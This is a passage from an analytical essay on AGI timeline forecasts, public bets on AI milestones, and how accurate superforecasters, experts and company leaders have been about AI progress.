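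Their simple version assumes that the gain from AI grows exponentially. The gain is the uplift minus one, since an uplift of 1 means no gain. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a gain that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 at AC. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts AC in May 2028. The group expects uplift to grow somewhat faster than exponentially, and Kokotajlo's overall median was half a year earlier.

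Estimates of the current uplift vary widely. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April survey. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers, an uplift of 1.04 gives AC in the spring of 2030 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027. Even the lowest estimate delays AC by only about two years, as long as the gain keeps doubling every five months. That doubling time comes largely from the same staff surveys. The trend still holds if employees overestimate the uplift by a constant factor, but not if their enthusiasm has been growing.

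All three inputs (time horizon, uplift and revenue) gave similar dates for AC, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the inputs only set how much effective compute AC requires. The rest of the model was the same each time, so the agreement could not reveal an error there. The group remained very unsure, and Lifland's 80% range for AC ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### The November forecast

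In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast when the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive. METR had attributed perhaps 80% of the doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI, so Lifland's group inferred that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. They then tried several simple ways of extending the recent data.

| Method | What it extrapolates | SAR date |
|---|---|---|
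| Research taste | The recent rate of AI progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing effect of each extra point of AI ability on research speed | July or December 2027 |
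| Tom Davidson's toy model | Better AI software speeding up further software progress | Sometime in 2027 |

The group treats research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue, as the main thing AI research still needs from people. The method gives July or September, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The method based on ECI points gives July if AI contributed almost nothing to research a year earlier, and December if staff reports of AI's past contribution are accurate.

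The five methods pointing to 2027 or 2028 share most of their assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. All assume that nobody deliberately slows development much and that progress does not run into a new obstacle before SAR. They also rely on about a year of data, much of it from Anthropic or from METR's study of Anthropic. If that year was unusual, several of the dates are wrong together. Davidson's model also assumes that software improvements can keep accelerating without more hardware. The research taste, labour uplift and automation methods all leave out any further speed-up as AI takes over more of the work, which pushes their dates later.

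The group also ran the full AI Futures Model and kept only the simulated histories that matched an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for SAR in those histories was February 2027, earlier than the date from any of the simple methods. When the group also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the median moved later, because the two values together implied slower growth in AI's contribution than in most of the histories selected at first.

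Those histories had been rare in the group's forecasts less than three months earlier. Even in the fastest, Kokotajlo's, an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November had less than a 4% chance. Either an unlikely event happened, the model was wrong, or the estimate of 1.7 is too high. Suppose a forecaster was 80% sure that the model was sound, and thought such an acceleration had a 40% chance if the model was wrong. If the estimate of 1.7 is right, their confidence in the model should fall to about 29%. Lifland and colleagues accept that the model was wrong in some way, but they reached no firm conclusion about the cause.

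The failure is a reason to doubt the February 2027 date, which comes from the few simulations in which the model happened to be right. It does not show that the group leans towards early dates, since the model had predicted slower progress. The estimate itself is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times the historical rate. If AI caused 80% of that smaller speed-up, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.24 instead of 1.7, which would be much less surprising.

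Mowshowitz agrees that the group was right to move its dates earlier but worries that some people are overreacting. He warns on thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change when things happen. He also thinks many forecasters should have changed their dates months before. Three consecutive moves in the same direction somewhat support that criticism, because a forecaster who has fully absorbed the evidence should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier.

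### What company leaders expect

The leaders of AI companies mostly give dates in the same range. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in *AI 2027* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said in January 2025 that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027. A year later, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that very powerful AI might be only one or two years away but could also take considerably longer.

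Sam Altman of OpenAI announced in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added that it might completely fail. This is a target, not a forecast, but a company is unlikely to announce a target it considers hopeless. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said there was a 50% chance that AI would have all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said there that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and would be by 2027 at the latest. These statements came before METR's November estimate.

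Insiders see models before release and know how much those models help their own researchers. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) that Anthropic's acceleration becomes clear only when its internal models are included. He thinks METR's findings shouldn't have surprised anyone who had listened to the companies. However, Anthropic had METR redact some of the most informative evidence, so outsiders still can't fully check the conclusion.

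The same leaders gain from being believed, because a company that seems close to AGI can raise money and recruit more easily. But these incentives don't explain why their dates differ. Hassabis and Musk both benefit from optimism about AI, yet Hassabis gives a noticeably later date than Musk.

In their April update, Kokotajlo and colleagues make a modest argument for listening to insiders. If nobody at the AI companies expected AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must count slightly in its favour. How much it counts depends on how often insiders would make the same prediction if it were false, as with experts who say "decades". Suppose company leaders would predict AGI within five years 90% of the time when it really is that close, and 60% of the time when it isn't. Hearing the prediction should then raise an estimate of 30% to about 39%.

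## What wagers on AI progress reveal

People who bet on AI can lose money, whereas company leaders lose little when their predictions of AGI turn out wrong. Bettors also have to agree beforehand on an event, a deadline and odds. Some bet partly so that others will take their views seriously. In February 2026, the writer Freddie deBoer complained in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects Over the Next Three Years* that nobody takes scepticism about AI seriously without a bet.

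In their conversation with Patel, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Suppose they had bet on it, with Kokotajlo staking $35 against Erdil's $65. The bet would break even at a probability of 35%, and each man would expect to gain at least $15 by his own estimate. In general, someone who stakes *a* to win *b* gains on average if the probability of winning is above *a*/(*a* + *b*). Accepting a bet therefore shows only which side of the break-even point a person's estimate is on, not how far it is from that point.

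Most disputes about AI are too vague to bet on as stated. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a disagreement about whether AI will dramatically change the world economy. He calls this description "vague poetry" and then gives the exact wording of a $5,000 bet that runs to the end of 2044.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) shows how detailed the terms of a bet can be. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, which implies a 20% chance that MacAskill's side wins. They win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15% above its previous peak, which must be at least a year old. Measuring from the peak excludes rebounds from recessions, and another clause excludes AI systems from the population figure. The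 five agreed on these terms on social media within about two days.

### Terms and results

| For fast progress | Against | Event and deadline | Stakes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Mitchell Kapor | A computer passes a strict Turing test by the end of 2029 | $20,000 for the winner's charity | Open |
| Matthew Barnett | Bryan Caplan | AI gets an A on five of six economics exams by 30 January 2029 | $500 each | Deadline ahead; Caplan expected to lose as early as 2023 |
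| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Paul Christiano | AI wins gold at a Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | No money; at least 16% against 8% | Yudkowsky won |
| Miles Brundage | Gary Marcus | AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027 | Brundage $20,000, Marcus $2,000 | Open |
| Anyone who accepts | Vasco Grilo | Superintelligent AI by the end of 2028 | $10,000 each | Offer; no prominent taker when Grilo reported in January 2025 |

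In a Turing test, judges chat by text with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. *Bet 1* (2002) is the public record of the wager between Kurzweil, an inventor, and Kapor, a software entrepreneur, and gives the stakes. Under the rules in Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness must match or beat that of at least two of the three people.

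The bet's strict rules already mattered in 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed an easier version of the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, although accepting it would have helped his side, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. In late 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass in time, in answer to the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020).

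Caplan made the exam bet after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm. In *AI Bet!*, he argues that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of the claims made for them. A reader replied that anyone who always relies on this base rate will be right 95% of the time but miss every technology that transforms the world. Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, paid his $500 in advance. Barnett can appeal to another economist if he thinks an exam was flawed or Caplan graded it unfairly.

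Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, an A. Caplan had expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He had suspected that the exam was in GPT-4's training data, but friends assured him that it wasn't. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports a score of 74 out of 90 on an exam from autumn 2023, where 50 was enough for an A. A bet can stay open after one side has changed its mind. After the first A, Caplan gave himself a 10 to 15% chance of winning by luck but declined to concede, noting that inflation was shrinking what he would have to repay.

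Yudkowsky and Christiano, an AI safety researcher, recorded probabilities without staking money. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. They had also talked about "the end of 2025", which would have allowed an AI built after that summer's contest. Christiano noted in the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* that the two deadlines caused confusion about what would settle the question.

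The confusion turned out not to matter. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* recounts that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal level in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. But Yudkowsky had also thought gold unlikely. When someone opened a prediction market in 2022 on whether an AI would win gold, a commenter bet it down from 58% to 40%, which was still more than twice Yudkowsky's probability. Yudkowsky won because his estimate was closer than Christiano's, but many other people's estimates were closer than either.

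Marcus and Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, published the terms of their bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (2024). Their ten tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-calibre discoveries "with little or no human involvement". AI must manage at least eight, including at least two of the four hardest: writing prize-worthy books, writing prize-worthy screenplays, making major discoveries, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. A panel of judges will decide what is feasible at modest cost, even if nobody has built it.

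Brundage gains on average only if his chance of winning is above 91% (20,000/22,000), so the odds suggest that he was very confident. They are almost no evidence of what Marcus believes, because he gains on average whenever that chance is below 91%, and both men warn readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. In January 2025, forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, but that figure is too old to show who is ahead now. Both men will donate their full stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only which charities get the money.

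Arguments about what counts have already begun. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Marcus, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that Alpöge guided the AI for months. By his account, the proof would not meet the bet's condition about human involvement.

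### Why a bet on AGI itself measures belief badly

Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect if they win, so in 2017 Caplan and Yudkowsky agreed that the sceptic would pay first. According to Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Having the sceptic pay first would also work for a bet on AGI.

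If the believer could earn nothing on the $100, the bet would be good for anyone who gave the event more than a 50% chance. But money paid now can earn interest. If it grows at a real rate *r* for *t* years, the believer has 100(1 + *r*)^*t* by the deadline and expects to repay 200(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the event. The two are equal when

p = 1 − (1 + r)^t / 2

| Years until repayment | No interest | 2% a year | 5% a year |
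|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 46% | 39% |
| 12 | 50% | 37% | 10% |
| 13 | 50% | 35% | 6% |

At a 5% real interest rate, the break-even chance falls to about 10% over twelve years and to about 6% over the almost thirteen years of Yudkowsky's bet. A person who thought the world would probably survive could therefore have expected to profit by taking Yudkowsky's side. At 5.5% the break-even chance is roughly zero, and Caplan describes the wager as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below that level. Yudkowsky also gave a motive other than profit when he asked Caplan to announce that the bet was an attempt to exploit Caplan's perfect betting record to save the world.

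A bet with the same stakes is better evidence of what people believe when its deadline is shorter. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan reports paying $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe $500 in real terms if the world survives until 2030. That is less than four years away, so at 5% interest Colbourn breaks even if the world has about a 40% chance of ending by then.

Colbourn had made a similar bet with Grilo in 2024, for €10,000 against €20,000 repaid after the end of 2027. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us all by the end of 2027*, Grilo calculated that he needed to expect at least 60% of the repayment, given a 5% annual return elsewhere. That expectation has to account for both the risk that Colbourn survives but doesn't pay and the risk that nobody survives. Even here, the terms don't match Colbourn's forecast. In the comments on that post, he says he would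 have preferred a five-year deadline but accepted an earlier one to get the first bet of its kind made.

A commenter also asked why Colbourn didn't take out a loan. Repaying double after three years and eight months amounts to paying about 21% interest a year, and neither Grilo nor a bank could collect if the world ended. Colbourn answered that he could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at around 10%, and would risk losing his collateral. Caplan argues that people who really expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to do so. But someone who puts the chance of doom at 30% expects a 70% chance of having to live with the debt, so they could seriously fear doom and still borrow moderately or not at all.

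Grilo's standing offer has the opposite problem, because payment comes after the event. In *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (2025), he offers to bet at even odds, which should appeal to anyone whose median date for superintelligent AI is before the end of 2028. One commenter replied that he expected to be either dead with an extra $10,000 or alive and $10,000 poorer. Others objected that money for AI safety is more useful now than in 2029, and that an ambiguous definition might make the bet impossible to settle.

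Let *v* be the value of a dollar after superintelligence compared with a dollar without it, and *q* the chance that Grilo pays. If the believer is certain to pay when they lose, an even bet breaks even at

p = 1 / (1 + qv)

With an 80% chance of payment and dollars that keep their full value, the believer needs a 56% chance of winning to break even. If dollars are also worth half as much, that rises to 71%. Grilo proposes moving the deadline. With the same 80% chance of payment, a believer 60% confident of winning by the new date would expect to gain 8% of the stake. He accepts that no deadline would work for someone pessimistic enough about being paid.

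Someone who expects automated AI research in 2027 could honestly refuse the bet, because the definition Grilo uses requires AI to match the best humans at every task, including physical sports. Grilo is therefore too quick to conclude that the lack of takers probably means people don't believe in short timelines.

People who bet are not a representative sample. They have money to spare, enjoy public argument or want attention for a cause, and they tend to hold strong views. Caplan's terms for betting on the end of the world attracted one taker in 2017 and, by his account, nobody else until Colbourn. Forecasters can also ignore an offer and lose no money if they are wrong. After Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by about the end of 2025, Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI by the end of 2025* publicised an offer to bet against the prediction, which the investor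 Damion Hankejh had raised to $10 million. In January 2026 Musk was predicting such AI by the end of that year.

### What a result is worth

Bets on intermediate milestones avoid most of these problems. An AI winning an Olympiad medal doesn't change the value of money or stop the loser from paying, and such bets are settled within a few years. The mathematician Daniel Litt, for example, started a discussion in March 2025 that led to a wager on whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal. By August 2026 he had conceded, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills – and then suddenly changed his mind* (2026). Dollars would probably still matter even when the growth bet paid out, but payment relies on the bettors' honour because nobody has set the money aside.

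Passing exams is not economically useful in itself, as one of Caplan's readers pointed out, so Barnett could win the bet easily while AI replaced few economists. Bettors choose events that are easy to check, and AI companies often find such events easier to train for too.

Christiano said in advance that if an AI won a gold medal and he lost the bet, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. The medal would settle whether AI had reached the milestone, but it would only double his odds of transformative AI by that date. He also listed questions about which he would learn little from the medal, such as whether extrapolating trends works, since theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate.

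He applied similar reasoning to the two forecasters. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so a reader who trusted them equally beforehand could afterwards trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, moving from 50% to 67%. Without a gold medal, the reader would have moved only to about 52% in Christiano's favour (odds of 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1), because both had expected that outcome. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, which is about a separate cash bet, discusses how hard it is in practice to get people to change their minds at all after such a result.

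A commenter thought even the doubling was far too much, and Christiano agreed that people could reasonably change their view very little, since neither forecaster had thought carefully about the Olympiad. If there is only a 50% chance that each number reflected the forecaster's general view of AI, and both views otherwise implied about 12%, the probabilities become 14% and 10%, and the reader moves from 50% to 58%. This weak evidence is why Christiano wanted more bets. Five independent results of that strength, all in one person's favour, would move the reader to about 84%, but bets on AI are rarely independent, because one surprising advance can settle several at once.

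## Who has been accurate so far

A settled bet shows which of two people was right about one question. Researchers have also compared forecasts from hundreds of people at a time with what happened. These comparisons are better evidence about which kinds of forecaster to trust.

The oldest forecasts expected progress much too soon. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference suggested that ten scientists could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

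In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that over a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They found little difference between the dates given by experts and non-experts, or between recent predictions and those that had already failed.

People could reasonably keep predicting the same number of years until AGI if it had the same chance of arriving each year until it did, but experts should then at least know that chance better than others do. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander offers a less flattering explanation, citing Platt's Law, which holds that forecasts of transformative AI are always about thirty years away. That is soon enough to interest listeners, but late enough that the forecaster will probably have retired by then.

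### The surveyed researchers' milestones

AI Impacts' 2016 survey asked researchers when they expected human-level AI and 32 narrower milestones. They expected many of the milestones within ten years, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the survey, noted that these would show how reliable individual experts were.

Alexander graded the milestones in 2023 and found no consistent bias, with six coming earlier than the median forecast and six later. The only result outside the experts' 90% range was that AI had still not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. The experts had predicted that AI would be able to write a high-school history essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that it could do so that year.

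The survey respondents were much better at predicting how many milestones AI would reach than which ones. Their median forecasts had AI reaching 11 of the 32 milestones in 2023 or earlier, and Alexander marked 11 as achieved, but only five milestones were in both groups. Picking 11 at random would have matched about four. The grading is also subjective, and in his table for the next survey, Alexander left out the marks for two of the 11 he had counted as achieved.

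AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, and the answers were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the researchers expected, eight of them outside the researchers' 90% ranges, and none came later. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, a poker program beat top professionals in 2019, but respondents expected that in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones within about three months of the survey, though respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years.

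Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever year they are asked. The surveys were six years apart, and the typical milestone's expected date moved three years later, about half as far as it would have if respondents had repeated the same number of years. Someone who always answers "six years" will look accurate if the event happens six years later and badly wrong if it happens in three months, so luck may explain much of the good result from 2016.

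### Contests with superforecasters

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI's benchmark scores a year ahead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 57.1% on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. The actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%.

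According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus were the best calibrated in the 2021–2023 contests, while the superforecasters at the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still predicted scores that were too low.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested superforecasters on a wider range of subjects. In 2022, 169 people, roughly half superforecasters and half experts, forecast threats to humanity such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what AI later achieved.

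| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts were less surprised. If the four results were independent, their combined probability would be about 65 times as high under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If one underlying surprise caused all four, the ratio would be only about 3. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because all four results depend on language models getting better at reading and reasoning.

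Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. For example, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. A general habit of underrating new technology therefore can't explain their errors about AI.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than the algorithm. This supports using trends for short-term forecasts, although the institute notes that many of its questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen, which favors simple algorithms.

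### A survey about 2025

Not every group underestimated AI. The website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress through 2025, and 421 replied, most of whom came through its newsletter and social media posts. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so the group already leaned towards early dates. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
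|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI considers these medians mostly close, except on Cybench. It has since corrected the OSWorld result upwards from 66.3%, so that forecast was less accurate than it first appeared. The FrontierMath forecast was also somewhat easier to make, because OpenAI's o3 had raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey. Still, the respondents came much closer than the forecasters in Steinhardt's contests or the 2022 tournament, and they overestimated progress on SWE-bench.

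They did worse on questions about revenue and public opinion. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the current rate of sales extended over a year) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

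A median forecast can be accurate even when individual forecasters are overconfident, like the readers who gave Carlini 90% ranges that were far too narrow. The questions concerned 2027 and 2030, so nobody can yet tell whether those readers expected too much progress or too little.

### Todd's scoring of 2025 and 2026

Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he joined the LEAP panel that August. In October 2026 he compared these forecasts and other people's with what had happened.

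| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (contest programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
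| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were higher than most of the panel's but still far too low. Todd's other forecasts were more accurate. The forecast of a six-hour 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 looked on track in October, though the forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may turn out too high. Three of Todd's forecasts fell within the stated ranges, and the two that missed underestimated the pace of progress.

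Todd blames two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd had also misread low scores. On a benchmark where scores double at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Starting from 4%, a forecaster who adds two points per step expects 14% after five more steps, but five doublings would exceed 100%, so the benchmark would be nearly exhausted.

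Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI is too strong for FrontierMath. AI Digest's median respondent predicted 40% for the end of 2025, more than half a year before Todd predicted 32% for the end of 2026. His conclusion fits the LEAP panel better. Predicting a score of 60% by 2030 on the hardest LiveCodeBench Pro problems was enough to be in the top quarter of superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

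*AI 2027* is one of the most accurate forecasts in Todd's comparison, despite its reputation for being extreme. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But Todd puts overall progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

The scenario's authors had been harder on themselves. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put the pace at about 65% in February, then raised it to about 75% in July as more data came in. The figure depends on how one averages: in February the typical individual prediction was running at 84%, but the authors preferred to group related predictions first. Single measures varied widely:

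- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, against $18 billion in the scenario.
- The best SWE-bench score in mid-2025 was 74.5%. The scenario had 85%.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- The 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in the authors' model, but at 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

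Dividing the scenario's waiting time by the pace of progress gives a date. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, spread the development from fully automated coding to superintelligence over 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same events would run from about December 2027 to mid-2029, and at 90%, from about March 2027 to spring 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly later, so they moved the February estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

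By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that AI's contribution to its own progress was five months ahead of the scenario. But Naam found that the length of real tasks AI completes inside OpenAI had grown much more slowly from June to October than the scenario implied. A single figure for the scenario's pace does not show these differences.

### Optimists who missed

People who expect fast progress have also been wrong. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the 11 prominent predictions it follows and marked four as wrong. In one of the four, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The other three came from company leaders. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025,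 and Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one correct prediction was that an AI would win Olympiad gold.

One of the five predictions succeeded, but five are too few to give a reliable success rate. The site also selects "the loudest" predictions, which tend to be the most extreme.

The misses also differ in size. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, according to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026). By January 2026, the head of Anthropic's coding product was saying AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Amodei's prediction was off by about four months if he meant Anthropic's code, and by much more if he meant all code, since an AI company adopts its own tools faster than most businesses do.

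Musk has kept pushing back his forecast. Intelligibberish reports that when he was asked in May 2024 how long it would be until AGI, he answered "Next year." He later moved his deadline for AI smarter than any human from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. His forecasts follow the pattern of Platt's Law, in which AI always stays the same distance away, but with a wait of one year instead of thirty.

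Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months. Amodei's claim fits the rule if he meant Anthropic. But Todd worked out the rule after seeing the results, and many outcomes would fit a range that wide. The rule is also about short-term forecasts of products and abilities. Nobody has tested it on predictions like Hinton's, which was about an entire profession and still hasn't come true five years after its deadline.

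Forecasters have mostly been right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement were correct, but asks where the growth and job losses are. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expected an economic upheaval by now. But it does little to show whether early or late AGI forecasts are more accurate, because many people in both camps, including Todd, expected the economy to carry on as usual.

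### From one year to twenty

Most of these results concern forecasts one to three years ahead, and a forecast of AGI in 2050 may depend on different judgements. The available evidence suggests that accuracy on short-run questions is a poor guide to who is right about distant ones. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks. Those estimates were of catastrophe rather than AGI dates, but in the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 respondents, although the 2050 median in her 2020 report now looks much too late.

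This is less surprising if one separates the speed of progress from the distance to AGI. Benchmark results test a forecaster's estimate of speed. Suppose someone expects AGI in 24 years and then learns that benchmark scores are rising twice as fast as they thought. If AGI requires only benchmark progress, the wait falls to 12 years. But if they had allowed six years for the benchmarks and 18 for abilities that no benchmark measures, it falls only to 21. Epoch AI points out that Erdil and Lifland disagree mainly about how informative benchmarks are about AGI. A surprisingly high FrontierMath score is therefore weak evidence against Erdil's date, but strong evidence against a late date that assumed slow progress on such tests.

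Long-range answers are also less stable than short-range ones. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists. In a later survey, they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound change, which may explain part of the drop. The experts' figures on the Bostrom question came from only five AI specialists. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of argument, with rewards for persuasive reasoning, hardly changed either side's views.

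Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some forecasting researchers think AI's abilities rise together, so forecasters' errors on AI from 2022 to 2026 could be one large mistake repeated across many questions. On this view, a good forecaster was unlucky once and should expect future errors in both directions. Other researchers think the method is at fault. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things happened in the past and adjust slightly, which may work badly in a field where progress follows the growth of computing power.

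The second explanation seems more likely, at least for superforecasters. They underestimated progress in Steinhardt's contests, in the 2022 tournament, and again on the LEAP panel, by which time the earlier misses were well known. One piece of bad luck is unlikely to explain all three. The Metaculus crowd's AI forecasts were less accurate than its forecasts overall, but still useful. In an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions cited by Alexander, the crowd easily beat Laplace's rule, by 1.25 points on all questions and 0.88 points on the 56 about AI.

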